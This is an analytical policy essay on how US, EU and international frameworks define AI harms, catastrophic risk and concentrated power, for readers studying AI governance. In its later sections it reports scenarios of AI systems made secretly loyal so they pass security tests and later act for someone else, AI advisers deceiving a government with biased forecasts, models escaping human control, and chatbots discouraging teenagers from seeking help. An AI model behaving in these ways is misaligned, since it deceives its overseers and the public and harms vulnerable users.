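Other laws address a specific injury, regardless of the system's purpose or the decision it supports. Curl and Rozenshtein report that nearly all US states prohibit intimate deepfakes, which are realistic AI-generated sexual images of people who did not consent to them. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 requires online platforms to remove such images when notified. Tennessee's ELVIS Act protects artists against AI copies of their voices. California's SB 243 and a New York law concern AI companions, which are chatbots people use for friendship or romance.

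Victims can usually tell when laws like these apply to them, which is harder when a law uses a phrase such as "principal basis". But legislators have to anticipate the injury, and people may not know that it has happened to them. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, collected billions of photographs from sites such as Facebook, and most of the people in them presumably never found out. Claims under older privacy laws, including an Illinois statute on biometric data, led to a $50 million settlement.

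Psychological injury is the hardest kind to define. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that a clinician may not be able to distinguish addiction to a chatbot from enthusiasm, and that the data that would help, such as how long someone spends on it, often belong only to the company under suspicion. A chatbot may also help some lonely users while it harms others. A law that banned emotionally engaging conversation would protect the users being harmed at the expense of those being helped.

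### A person, a group and a society

The best-known American scheme for separating levels of harm is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The framework recognises that individuals, groups, communities, organisations, society, the environment and the planet can all suffer harm. It defines harm to an individual as harm to a person's civil liberties, rights, "physical or psychological safety, or economic ...", as quoted in Hyperproof's *Navigating the NIST AI*, and gives discrimination as an example of harm to a group.

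Whether a harm counts as individual does not depend on the number of victims. A fraud that takes $10 from each of a million people harms a million individuals, each of whom can identify their loss. When the harm is discrimination, it may be impossible for each victim to identify what they lost.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women with equal qualifications apply for jobs, and a hiring tool passes on 200 of the men but only 100 of the women. At the men's rate, it would have passed on another 100 women, so about 100 of the 900 rejected women lost their chance because of the bias. Nobody can tell which 100. Each rejected woman has a 1 in 9 chance of being among them, which is too low to show that she would probably have succeeded without the bias. The harm to women as a group is still clear from the two rates. All of that harm happened to individuals, but a law that only recognised harm to identifiable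 individuals might miss most of it.

Harm to society affects something that people share, such as an election that voters can trust. The closest term in the EU's AI Act is "widespread infringement", an unlawful act that harms the "collective interests of individuals" in several member states. The European Commission's examples of these interests are environmental protection, public health and the functioning of democratic institutions, and it adds that they may conflict with what individuals prefer. Under the draft guidance, a provider must report a widespread infringement only if it is also a serious incident, so damage to democratic institutions would qualify only if it involved one of the four results that define such an incident, such as a breach of fundamental rights.

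NIST is revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The definition of harm to a person mentions none of these, so it may not change. The group and society levels are more likely to change, because misinformation and unequal treatment mostly fall under them.

### A hiring tool, a deepfake and a chatbot

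The biased hiring tool fits the European definition well. The draft guidance lists a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender as an example of a reportable breach of rights. It also lists the system as an example of indirect harm, since the employer pursues only the candidates the software lets through. If a shop rejects 12 people this way, the breach may still not be reportable, because 12 is hardly a large scale. In the United States, the rules depend on the employer. OMB's memorandum requires federal agencies to presume that the tool is high-impact, but it doesn't cover private companies. State rules may apply to them instead, such as Illinois's law on discriminatory AI in hiring.

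A deepfake of one person is harder to classify. The AI Act defines a "deep fake" as AI-generated or manipulated content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". This definition describes the content, not the damage. The image of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket that spread in 2023 would qualify, though it did not clearly injure anyone. An intimate deepfake of a private citizen can be devastating, yet on the Commission's narrow reading a breach of one person's rights is not a serious incident. Serious psychological illness would count, but only if the software belonged to a class of AI with a duty to report. OMB's definition does not cover the deepfake either, because nobody has made an official decision about the victim. Of the three approaches, only naming the injury in law clearly covers this case.

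A deepfake of a candidate released shortly before an election still harms one person, but it may also deceive voters. More than half of US states ban deceptive AI-generated campaign media or require disclaimers, according to Curl and Rozenshtein. Federal courts have blocked California's and Hawaii's laws on the ground that their breadth could deter parody and satire. The injury to a person depicted in a pornographic deepfake is easier to define than the injury to an electorate that has seen something false.

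The last case is a chatbot linked to its users' self-harm. Curl and Rozenshtein describe lawsuits alleging that chatbots discouraged teenagers from seeking help and contributed to suicides. OMB's definition fits this case worst, since a conversation is not usually a decision about anyone. The European definition covers the injury, because one death is enough, but a general chatbot is not normally a high-risk system. Its provider may instead have to report the incident because the underlying model carries systemic risk. For such models, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives a deadline of 10 days after a death and 15 days after serious harm to mental or physical health.

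The hardest question about the chatbot is still whether it caused a death. A person who kills themselves after months of conversation may also have been ill, bullied or bereaved, and a court may never find out what would have happened without the software. The rules for reporting deaths require less proof than a court would. According to act legal, a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough. The 600 separate deaths in the earlier example could therefore lead to 600 reports in Europe without meeting SB 53's definition of a catastrophe.

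### Six categories of harm, and where catastrophe goes

Curl and Rozenshtein wrote *Mapping AI Policy* for the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, to help legislators specify what a bill is for. Their six categories of harm are misinformation and disinformation, bias in automated decisions, loss of privacy and surveillance, economic harm and inequality from automation, security threats, and psychological harm. The list leaves out environmental damage and disputes over copyright in training data. The categories can overlap. When a shop uses AI to charge customers different prices, for example, it may invade their privacy, make them pay more, and discriminate if the higher prices correlate with race or religion.

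SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act appear under security threats, together with fraudulent emails and attacks that steal someone's chatbot history, and catastrophe has no category of its own. This grouping makes some sense, because someone can use the same skill to break into one person's account or a power station. But it puts the theft of one conversation in the same category as a biological weapon, so a legislator can learn little from the category about how severe a harm is.

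Some catastrophes fit poorly under "security threat". The discussion of that category covers attackers, hostile states and software weaknesses, but there is no separate discussion of a model that escapes its developer's control, which SB 53 covers. The other categories can also include very large harms. For example, if automation ruined the livelihoods of 20 million people, that would be an economic harm on this list but not a catastrophic risk under SB 53. Catastrophe is probably placed under "security threat" because that category mostly describes where the danger comes from, while the other five describe what happens to people or to the information they rely on.

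### Who decides what counts as harm

Companies also distinguish between kinds of harm when they propose laws. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) separates frontier AI from "widely-deployed" AI. It proposes a new regulatory organisation, funded by the industry and overseen by a federal agency, for frontier models that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For everyday applications, it would mostly rely on existing law, amended where necessary.

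Google justifies this division by arguing that the most advanced models raise national security questions, on which the federal government has intelligence and capabilities that others lack, and that these models change too fast for an ordinary agency. It says chatbots and other common applications raise social and consumer questions, and that anything "illegal to do without AI" is already illegal with it, so new rules could duplicate or contradict existing ones. Google therefore wants regulation to address what a system produces, based on evidence of real harm, and to accept some uncertainty to avoid slowing progress needlessly.

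For everyday AI, Google selects the problems it believes Americans care about most: jobs, children's safety, energy, the authenticity of content, copyright and privacy. Its proposals on children go well beyond existing law. Chatbots would have to avoid producing romantic content, claiming to be a person or encouraging emotional dependency, and would have to direct users who mention self-harm to crisis services. Discrimination has no heading of its own. Google comes closest to addressing it in a section about the workforce, where it supports "meaningful human oversight in critical employment decisions". The fact that discrimination is already illegal would not explain the omission, because many frauds and cyberattacks are illegal too.

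In *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, Gondwe (2026), who teaches journalism at the University of Alabama, objects to dividing harms into exceptional and familiar ones. Gondwe argues that a company that does this influences what lawmakers will notice. Existing laws mostly depend on identifying a specific act, a clearly injured person and a responsible institution. AI can spread harm across several companies, data sources and human decisions, which makes the act, the person and the institution hard to identify.

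The rejected women in the hiring example support part of this argument, because none of them can show that she is one of the 100. But discrimination law already lets people compare the rates at which an employer selects different groups, so the problem may be more a lack of access to the employer's data than a gap in the law. Gondwe's local newspaper is a stronger example. Chatbots summarise its reporting, fewer readers visit its website, and its advertising income falls, though nobody has clearly copied an article. The newspaper is identifiable and its loss is real, but Google's approach may not cover it because there may be no unlawful act.

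Gondwe accepts that several of Google's recommendations address real weaknesses, and does not claim that Google invented its concerns. Gondwe disagrees with Google about who should draw up the list of harms. Google's business depends on applications it would leave mostly to existing law, so legislators have reason to ask which harms are missing from its paper. They could ask the same of any company's proposal, including Anthropic's confidential draft bill.

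## What concentrated and unaccountable power means

Concentrated power is harder to define than catastrophic risk or harm to individuals because power can pass into very few hands without producing clear evidence of harm, such as a dead patient or a rejected job applicant. People may still receive their wages and benefits on time, and may discover what they have lost only when they object to a decision and find that nobody has to answer them. Several researchers and one chief executive have tried to define concentrated power.

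### The parts of the concept

In the earlier example, a company runs a country's benefit, tax and police systems, and ministers cannot replace it. The power might belong to the company as a whole, or only to its chief executive if the board never refuses anything. It extends to payments, tax records and arrests, but not to the army or the newspapers. How dangerous it is depends on how many people share the decisions, who can check or remove them, and whether the country could undo the arrangement, perhaps by spending five years building its own software.

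In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist, a definition they adapt from the sociologist Max Weber. Power in this sense is a capacity, so a company that ministers cannot compel has power even in a year when it grants their every request.

The number of power holders depends on whether one counts countries, firms or individual people. A country of 300 million people is one actor in a list of countries, and a firm with 5,000 employees is one in a list of firms. If a democracy came to dominate the world economy, power among states would be very concentrated, even though the democracy's government still answered to millions of voters.

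Some concentration of power is normal. *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's (2025) profile for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, starts by describing how concentrated power is now. The three richest men are worth around $1 trillion between them, and almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. But no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP, and no company earns as much as 1 per cent. The worry is that AI could concentrate power well beyond this range.

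### Concentration without unaccountability, and the reverse

Suppose one company supplies all the AI in a country's tax office. Auditors can inspect the software at any time, taxpayers can appeal to a court, and the minister can switch to another supplier with six months' notice. Control is concentrated, since every tax assessment depends on one company, but the company is still accountable to people who can question, correct or replace it.

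Suppose that 500 local police forces each buy location data from commercial brokers and use AI to work out who attends which church or clinic. None of the forces is powerful on a national scale. But if no judge has to approve the purchases and the people affected never learn of them, nobody can hold any of the forces accountable. American law already allows such purchases, and Amodei wants to close this gap in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

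Taxpayers can already appeal, so splitting the tax supplier into three companies would do little for them. Competition between police forces would not help the people they watch.

It also matters to whom the holder of power is accountable. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, and Bill Baer, a former head of federal antitrust enforcement, complain in Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026) that decisions about AI rest with a few individuals "responsible primarily to themselves and their shareholders". A chief executive whom shareholders can dismiss is accountable to them. But shareholders mostly want the company to do well, and someone whose benefit claim is refused by the company's software is unlikely to be a shareholder.

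### Stead and Hobbs's definition

Stead and Hobbs consider only the extreme case, which they define by three conditions. First, AI must enable "a single actor or small group of actors" to acquire economic, political, military or ideological power, including power over what people know. Second, the actor or group must use that power to "severely disempower a majority of people". Third, the disempowerment must become "structurally entrenched", creating an order that reinforces itself and "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed".

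The condition about AI is clearly met in some cases, but others are harder to judge. A general who takes a capital with autonomous drones clearly owes that power to AI. A dictator who has ruled for 20 years and then installs facial recognition may owe very little of it to AI. The definition doesn't specify how much AI must contribute, and the word "materially" in SB 53 has the same weakness.

"A majority of people" appears to mean a majority of everyone alive, or more than four billion people, since Stead and Hobbs describe the extreme risk as global. India and China together have about 2.9 billion, so even a complete coup in any one country would fall short unless the new rulers extended their power abroad. The threshold suits a definition of extreme risk, but if a legislature adopted it, the loss of its own country's democracy would not count.

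The definition and its explanation are also in tension over whether anyone has to use the power. The definition refers to "sufficient power" to disempower people, which is a capacity, but the explanation requires the actor to exercise that capacity. Suppose the head of an AI company could switch off every ministry in Europe but never does. The danger would already exist under the definition, but not under the explanation. Counting the capacity alone seems better, at least for policy, because the ministries would already hesitate to offend the company.

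Entrenchment is the most demanding condition. Stead and Hobbs describe several ways it could happen. A ruler may no longer need generals or senior officials who could organise a challenge. Ordinary people may lose the leverage their labour gave them, and rivals may never catch up with a self-reinforcing lead in AI. AI systems could preserve a leader's values after the leader's death, or a society could become unable to function without the technology. Entrenchment is easier to recognise afterwards, since a regime that looks permanent in its tenth year may collapse in its twentieth. A government that waited for proof of it would therefore act too late.

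The definition does not mention legality, so it applies equally to a small group that won power through elections, contracts and takeovers and to one that broke into the election authority's computers. SB 53, by contrast, excludes the federal government's lawful activity from catastrophic risk.

### Where 80,000 Hours and Amodei draw the line

80,000 Hours sets an even higher threshold. It is concerned that a handful of people could come to make every important decision about the future. A group that dominated five billion people and left the rest alone would meet Stead and Hobbs's definition but not this one. Even capturing the world's most powerful government would be only a step towards this outcome, since no single institution now makes all such decisions.

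The profile describes three ways of gaining concentrated and unaccountable power, which could reinforce one another. Someone could use AI to seize an institution, become so rich that institutions no longer matter, or interfere with other people's ability to understand events and organise opposition. The profile's hypothetical scenario combines all three. A company called Apex automates AI research in 2029, and a US government council that oversees national AI development gives it three of nine seats. Apex also supplies the council's security, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president proposes blocking a merger between Apex and another company, the council's models forecast economic collapse and the proposal fails. By 2035 the two companies could openly take over the council, but they don't need to.

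80,000 Hours says the scenario is stylised, but it is useful for testing definitions. It involves no coup, and most of its steps are appointments, contracts and advice. A lawyer might consider the hidden bias of Apex's advisers a crime, if anyone could detect it.

Amodei, who runs one of the companies that such a scenario might involve, worries instead about a "surprise seizure of power" by any of several dangerous actors, with AI giving them enormous power while "routing around existing mechanisms of democratic oversight". He does not specify how few people must hold power or how many must lose it. Most of his examples concern the state, such as a drone army that obeys unlawful orders, or a system that infers the intimate details of every citizen's life from widely available data. But he also cites the East India Company and America's Gilded Age, when companies captured states or began to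 behave like them, and concludes that neither governments nor companies can safely have complete control of AI.

80,000 Hours defines the danger by its outcome, while Amodei defines it by which check on power fails. Amodei's definition is less exact, but a legislator can apply it sooner, because anyone with access to the contract can see whether a court has the power to stop a military drone. Whether 20 people will control the future can't be observed in 2026.

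### Markets, repression, seizure and drift

The phrase "concentration of power" covers at least four processes, any of which can happen without the others. If a country buys nearly all its AI from one company, that is market concentration. If the government uses the software to find and arrest its critics, that is repression. If the president uses it to cancel an election and hold the capital, that is a seizure of power by a few people. If elections still take place 30 years later but ministers sign whatever the software drafts because nobody understands the alternatives, that is gradual disempowerment.

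In a concentrated market, a few companies control things that others need. According to Stead and Hobbs, Nvidia's chips made up 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Wheeler and Baer add that many cloud providers also develop models, so they compete with their own customers. They call the result "innovation by permission". A start-up that builds a tax adviser on another company's model must pay what the owner charges, and may have to close if the owner withdraws access.

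The start-up's founders lose money and choices, but they can still vote. A concentrated market can also still have competition. In June, Cotra (2026) observed in *Could a company overpower nations?* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within months of one another in capability and that ChatGPT and Claude were fairly interchangeable.

Automating AI research might change this. Suppose the leading company is three months ahead, and its AI then makes research ten times faster. If its rivals still need three months to reach the same point, the leader will by then have made progress that used to take two and a half years. Cotra and 80,000 Hours both take this possibility seriously, though 80,000 Hours allows that the effect may be weak or that rivals may catch up.

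Repression usually strengthens people who already rule. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* lists four tools that Amodei feared in an earlier essay: swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, propaganda tailored to each person over years, and an AI that advises the state on strategy. Surveillance used to require informers and clerks in proportion to the number of people watched, but software that reads every message removes most of that work.

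Researchers disagree about how much this helps autocrats. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute, accepts that AI gives them scale, speed and efficiency, but argues that it also helps activists organize and makes corruption harder to hide. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) disputes the common view of AI as a breakthrough for repression and argues that it has inherent weaknesses.

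*Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) describes another problem for autocrats, the trade-off between loyalty and competence in their subordinates. The general who wins wars is also the one best placed to stage a coup, so dictators have often preferred mediocre subordinates and governed badly as a result. Dictators can use AI to escape this trade-off, either by replacing officials or by monitoring them, for example by flagging a change in someone's spending without relying on an informer who has their own interests. The paper's title suggests that Gunitsky doubts this will work.

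### Why replacing soldiers and officials removes a check

Seizing power has always required help. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, point out that even dictators depend on soldiers to use force, civil servants to carry out decisions and a large workforce to keep the economy going. These people can refuse, delay, leak or resign, but an AI workforce that is "singularly loyal" to one person would not.

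Some invented numbers show how much protection this gives. Suppose an unlawful order needs ten commanders to carry it out, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all ten obey is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 per cent. If the commanders are replaced with ten copies of one AI system that also has a 20 per cent chance of refusing, the copies are likely to decide alike, so the chance that all ten obey is about 80 per cent. If the developer has trained the system to obey the president whatever the law says, the chance is close to 100 per cent.

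Real officers are less independent than this calculation assumes. They watch one another, and if a few look likely to win, they can persuade the rest to join them. 80,000 Hours notes that a few battalions have sometimes taken a country by persuading other forces not to intervene. Human officers are therefore a weaker check than the 11 per cent figure implies. Ten copies of a system that reliably refuses unlawful orders would also be safer than ten officers. The risk depends on whom the system obeys, and a small number of people may decide that during its training.

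Davidson and colleagues describe two further dangers. The first is that a developer could make AI systems secretly loyal, so that they pass a military's security tests and later act for someone else. A company's chief executive could have one generation of AI build that loyalty into the next without any other human knowing. The second is that a few senior people could have sole access to AI that is better than any human expert at strategy, weapons design or hacking, and could use it to gain enough power to make a coup possible.

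Resistance after a coup would also be harder. A general strike works because an economy stops without its workers, but Davidson and colleagues argue that AI workers could keep it running. The new rulers could then replace even the people who had helped them.

### Losing influence when nobody takes it

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a danger that could arise without a conspiracy. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well for two reasons: people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and institutions depend on human work. This dependence may matter more, but it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

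Kulveit and colleagues' clearest example is taxation. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them educated, healthy and reasonably content. If most revenue came from the profits of AI companies, that reason would weaken. The researchers compare this with states that live on oil revenue, where rulers can depend less on taxpayers and buy the loyalty of elites and the army. But Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy, although it already was one when it found oil. Strong institutions may therefore survive for some time when a government depends less on its taxpayers, but this isn't guaranteed.

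Companies, countries and officials face the same pressure. A company that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to one that does not, and a country fears falling behind its rivals. Officials who use AI to draft and interpret laws may need more AI to check the results. These pressures can exist even if nobody involved wants power and each AI system does exactly what its user asks.

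Obvious remedies can make matters worse. If a government taxes AI companies and pays a generous income to everyone who has lost a job, it solves the immediate problem of poverty, but citizens who once financed the state now depend on it. Kulveit and colleagues therefore distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be rich but have little say, from absolute disempowerment, in which they cannot secure even land, energy and food. They think disempowerment could become irreversible, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

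The argument depends heavily on AI continuing to improve and competition continuing to reward its use. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technical progress as an assumption they share. If AI stayed bad at some essential kinds of work, the people who did that work would keep their leverage.

Gradual disempowerment does not fit Stead and Hobbs's definition, which requires an actor who acquires power and uses it. They treat the loss of human leverage as a way for someone to entrench a position they have already gained. The difference matters to lawmakers because a prosecutor can charge the organisers of a coup and a competition authority can investigate a monopolist, but everyone who contributes to gradual disempowerment may have acted lawfully and for ordinary reasons.

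### Forethought's estimates

In November 2026, the newsletter of Forethought, the research organisation that published *AI-Enabled Coups*, carried *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026). One of its estimates is a probability of about 23 per cent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future.

The figure assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. It therefore excludes worlds in which AI escapes human control. Someone who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that both assumptions hold would get about 11.5 per cent from the worlds where they do, and would still have to add something for the worlds where they don't. Because of the limit of 25 people, the figure also excludes cases such as a ruling party whose 500 senior members share power.

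More than half of the 23 per cent involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes through company leaders alone come to about 8 per cent, or roughly a third of the total. This share is smaller, according to nonplus, because a company has to get past its own government, which can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it.

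These are one person's judgements, as nonplus makes clear. The ranges are wide, and the figures combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are "more fine-grained gut estimates". Such models can be very sensitive to small changes in their inputs. If a route requires five steps and each has an 80 per cent chance, the route has a 33 per cent chance. If each step has a 70 per cent chance, which few people could distinguish from 80 by intuition, the route's chance falls to 17 per cent. The ranking of the routes is probably more informative than the numbers, because it depends on an argument that others can examine.

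Agreement among the researchers is only limited evidence that they are right. Hadshar wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, co-wrote the report on coups and commented on drafts of Stead and Hobbs's definition. 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working on the problem, so shared assumptions could easily go unchallenged.

### Companies or heads of government

Wheeler and Baer disagree with nonplus about where to look. They call the concentration of AI decisions in a few companies a "more immediate and tangible risk" than machines escaping human control. They say the companies now leading in AI include several that fought regulation in the early internet era and chose to profit while society suffered from lost privacy and misinformation. Google, Amazon and Meta all give money to Brookings, which says that donations did not influence the piece. Those donors are unlikely to have chosen its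 argument.

Some of the disagreement arises because Wheeler and Baer are writing about who sets prices, rules and access today, while the estimates by nonplus concern permanent control of the future. To gain that kind of control, a company would need some way to deal with the police and the army. A company can therefore be the more immediate danger even if a head of government is the greater one.

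But they also differ over how far governments can restrain companies. According to nonplus, the government is the main obstacle in a company's way. Wheeler and Baer describe a White House that leaves AI policy to Congress and says little about the responsibility of the companies involved. If Tim Wu is right that concentrated industries capture their regulators, the government could be a weaker obstacle than nonplus supposes, and the 8 per cent figure could be too low.

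In a January essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei discusses authoritarian governments and then writes that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves". He argues that these companies control data centres and frontier models, and that some are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users, whom they could try to brainwash.

A law aimed only at companies might increase the danger from the state. 80,000 Hours gives the example of government oversight that makes it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. Weakening the state's hold over AI companies could make it easier for a company and harder for officials. nonplus ranks an alliance between a head of government and an AI company among the most likely routes to a seizure of power. Neither approach would do much about such an alliance, because each party would have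 a reason not to check the other.

### What a statute would need

A bloodless seizure of power falls below the thresholds in the state laws on catastrophic risk and in the FRONTIER Act. A legislature could not simply add Stead and Hobbs's definition to the harms these laws cover, because a court would have to decide when disempowerment is "severe" and what it means to contest an order "meaningfully". The court might also be one of the institutions that had lost its power, and its ruling would then have little effect.

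Older law mostly does without a definition of this kind. The US Constitution divides power between institutions and forbids particular acts, but it does not define how much power amounts to tyranny. Amodei's list of existing protections includes the First, Fourth and Fifth Amendments, the Posse Comitatus Act (which restricts the use of federal troops to enforce the law at home) and FISA (which governs surveillance for foreign intelligence). Each concerns conduct that a judge can recognise, such as a search or the use of soldiers as police.

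AI makes some of those acts harder to recognise. Amodei argues that civil liberties law was not written for systems that can infer a person's private life from data already in circulation, and that such inference may involve no search for a judge to examine. A legislature could respond by prohibiting new acts, such as deploying a military system trained to obey one official even against a court order. A judge could apply that rule before anyone had seized power, but would need access to the system's training and instructions.

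## International and European documents that cover all three

The EU's AI Act and several international documents cover weapons, discrimination and threats to democracy together, and a few also cover concentrated power. They differ much more in what they require to be done about each risk than in which risks they cover. European law also has a broad category that could include a coup without casualties, which falls outside every American definition of catastrophic risk.

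### Systemic risk in the AI Act

The EU AI Act defines a systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the developer to the companies that build products on its model, and then to their customers.

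This definition has no minimum number of casualties and no list of causes. An AI system that altered vote counts could qualify because it would harm society as a whole. Discrimination against a million job applicants could also qualify, because equal treatment is a fundamental right, but a single unlawful rejection could not, because its effects would not spread at scale.

Read literally, the condition about the market means that even a danger to public health counts only if it has a significant impact on the EU market. The likely reason is that the EU AI Act is formally a measure to improve the internal market, while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, "including democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection" (Article 1). The condition probably excludes little in practice, since anything that disrupts life in several member states also disrupts trade.

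The requirement that a risk be "specific" is harder to meet. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so a danger that older or smaller models pose equally is arguably not systemic. Simple hiring software could reject women long before frontier models existed, so a developer could argue that bias is not a systemic risk. A critic could reply that a frontier model might infer from the wording of a letter that an applicant is pregnant, which the older software could not do.

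The definition of high-impact capabilities also shifts as the technology improves, while the compute threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it. If a developer trained one of the world's best models in 2024 with 3 × 10^25 operations, and fifty other models were better by 2027, the model would no longer have high-impact capabilities under the definition. But it would still be above the 10^25 threshold, so the law would still presume that it has them.

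In a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's guidance on systemic risk say they wrote the guidance for about 5 to 15 companies, whereas estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to consider raising the threshold, adding criteria based on capabilities, or giving developers a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption.

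### The two lists in the Code of Practice

Developers of models with systemic risk have a legal duty to assess and reduce those risks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to do so. Companies can choose whether to sign it, and signing is not conclusive proof that they comply with the Act. A signatory must always assess four "specified" risks:

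- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** a model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier or more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".
- **Cyber offence:** a model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** a model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of "high-stakes decision-makers" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

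The signatory must also look for other systemic risks, starting with a list of candidates from five types. These types match the five interests in the legal definition, which range from public health to society as a whole. The code gives about a dozen examples, including major accidents, public mental health, freedom of expression, non-discrimination, privacy, the environment, the welfare of animals and other non-humans, economic security, democratic processes and non-consensual intimate images. The examples also include "concentration of power", which the code does not define and lists in the same clause as hateful and false content.

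The signatory then analyses each candidate risk and decides whether it is systemic. If it is, the signatory has to write scenarios for it, test the model, estimate the risk and decide whether it is acceptable, as it would for nerve gas. If it is not, the signatory can drop it. The signatory therefore makes the important decision about discrimination and concentrated power before any testing.

There is a fairly good case that concentration of power is a systemic risk under the code's own criteria. Suppose a company's model can automate AI research, and the company uses it to get so far ahead that no rival can catch up. The code lists the automation of AI research as a possible source of systemic risk. The danger depends on frontier capabilities, affects the EU market and spreads to every business that relies on the model. It also grows with capability, is hard to reverse and can be caused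 by a few actors, all of which the code treats as supporting evidence. Bias in hiring fits the frontier-capabilities criterion less well, because it does not need a frontier model.

But the company in this example would be judging whether its own success is dangerous. It has to report its process to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and the office could question its conclusion. The code does not spell out what a developer should do if it concludes that it is itself too powerful. The remedy is less obvious than for a chatbot that might help a terrorist, where the developer can add a safeguard.

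The four compulsory risks cover some ways of gaining power. In the 80,000 Hours scenario, Apex's AI advisers give the government biased forecasts to protect a merger. That is manipulation of high-stakes decision-makers, so a signatory would have to assess it. A model that a chief executive has made secretly loyal is harder to classify. "Loss of control" refers to humans losing the ability to direct a model, but here the chief executive can still direct it. The same heading includes "power-seeking behaviour", but that term describes the behaviour of the model rather than its owner.

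References to individual rights are spread more widely through the code. The code also lists "discriminatory bias" and the capability to cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" among the model tendencies and capabilities that can give rise to systemic risk. The entry on manipulation mentions exploitation based on protected characteristics, such as race or sex. Most of these references help developers decide what to look for. Manipulation is the only one of these risks that developers must assess, and only when it targets large populations or important decision-makers.

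### The G7 and OECD lists

Much of the EU's thinking about systemic risk came from the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies. In October 2023 the G7 published the Hiroshima code, a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code lists risks that developers should pay attention to: weapons, offensive hacking, models that copy themselves, bias and discrimination, threats to privacy and democratic values, and events that set off a chain reaction. *Recital 110* of the EU AI Act has nearly the same list, including the chain reaction that could affect "an entire city", and attributes it to "international approaches". Neither list mentions concentrated power.

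The recital therefore gives bias and privacy the same prominence as biological weapons. The Code of Practice takes the recital into account, as the Act required, but it makes addressing the risks of weapons, hacking and loss of control compulsory and lists bias and privacy as examples.

The OECD gave concentrated power a more prominent place. In *Assessing Potential Future Artificial Intelligence Risks, Benefits and Policy Imperatives* (2024), its expert group on the future of AI identified ten priority risks, including the concentration of power in a small number of companies or countries. The others include cyberattacks, manipulation and fraud, disasters in critical systems, invasive surveillance, AI whose objectives do not match what people want, races that leave too little time for safety, and growing inequality. Catastrophe, harm to individuals and concentrated power have equal standing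 on the list. The list is advice to governments on what to prepare for and does not require anyone to act.

Including countries as well as companies is useful. A rule about market share would cover a company that sells most of the world's AI, but not a government that controls most of the world's advanced chips, even though that government may be no less powerful.

### The International AI Safety Report

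The International AI Safety Report 2026 sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use covers scams, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks are those to the labour market and to human autonomy, meaning people's ability to think and choose for themselves.

A biological attack is therefore a systemic risk under the EU's code, but a malicious use in the report. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes the report's categories as based mainly on source and impact. This mixture explains some of the difference, because malicious use and malfunction describe how a harm starts, while "systemic" describes how far it reaches. None of the three categories indicates severity, so malicious use includes both a fake intimate image of one person and an engineered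 pathogen.

The 2025 edition had a section on market concentration and single points of failure. It covered the dominance of a few companies and the risk that, if hospitals, banks and other essential services relied on the same few models, one fault could affect them all at once. The 2026 edition has no such section. Its note on what the narrower scope leaves out mentions environmental damage, copyright, bias and privacy, but not market concentration.

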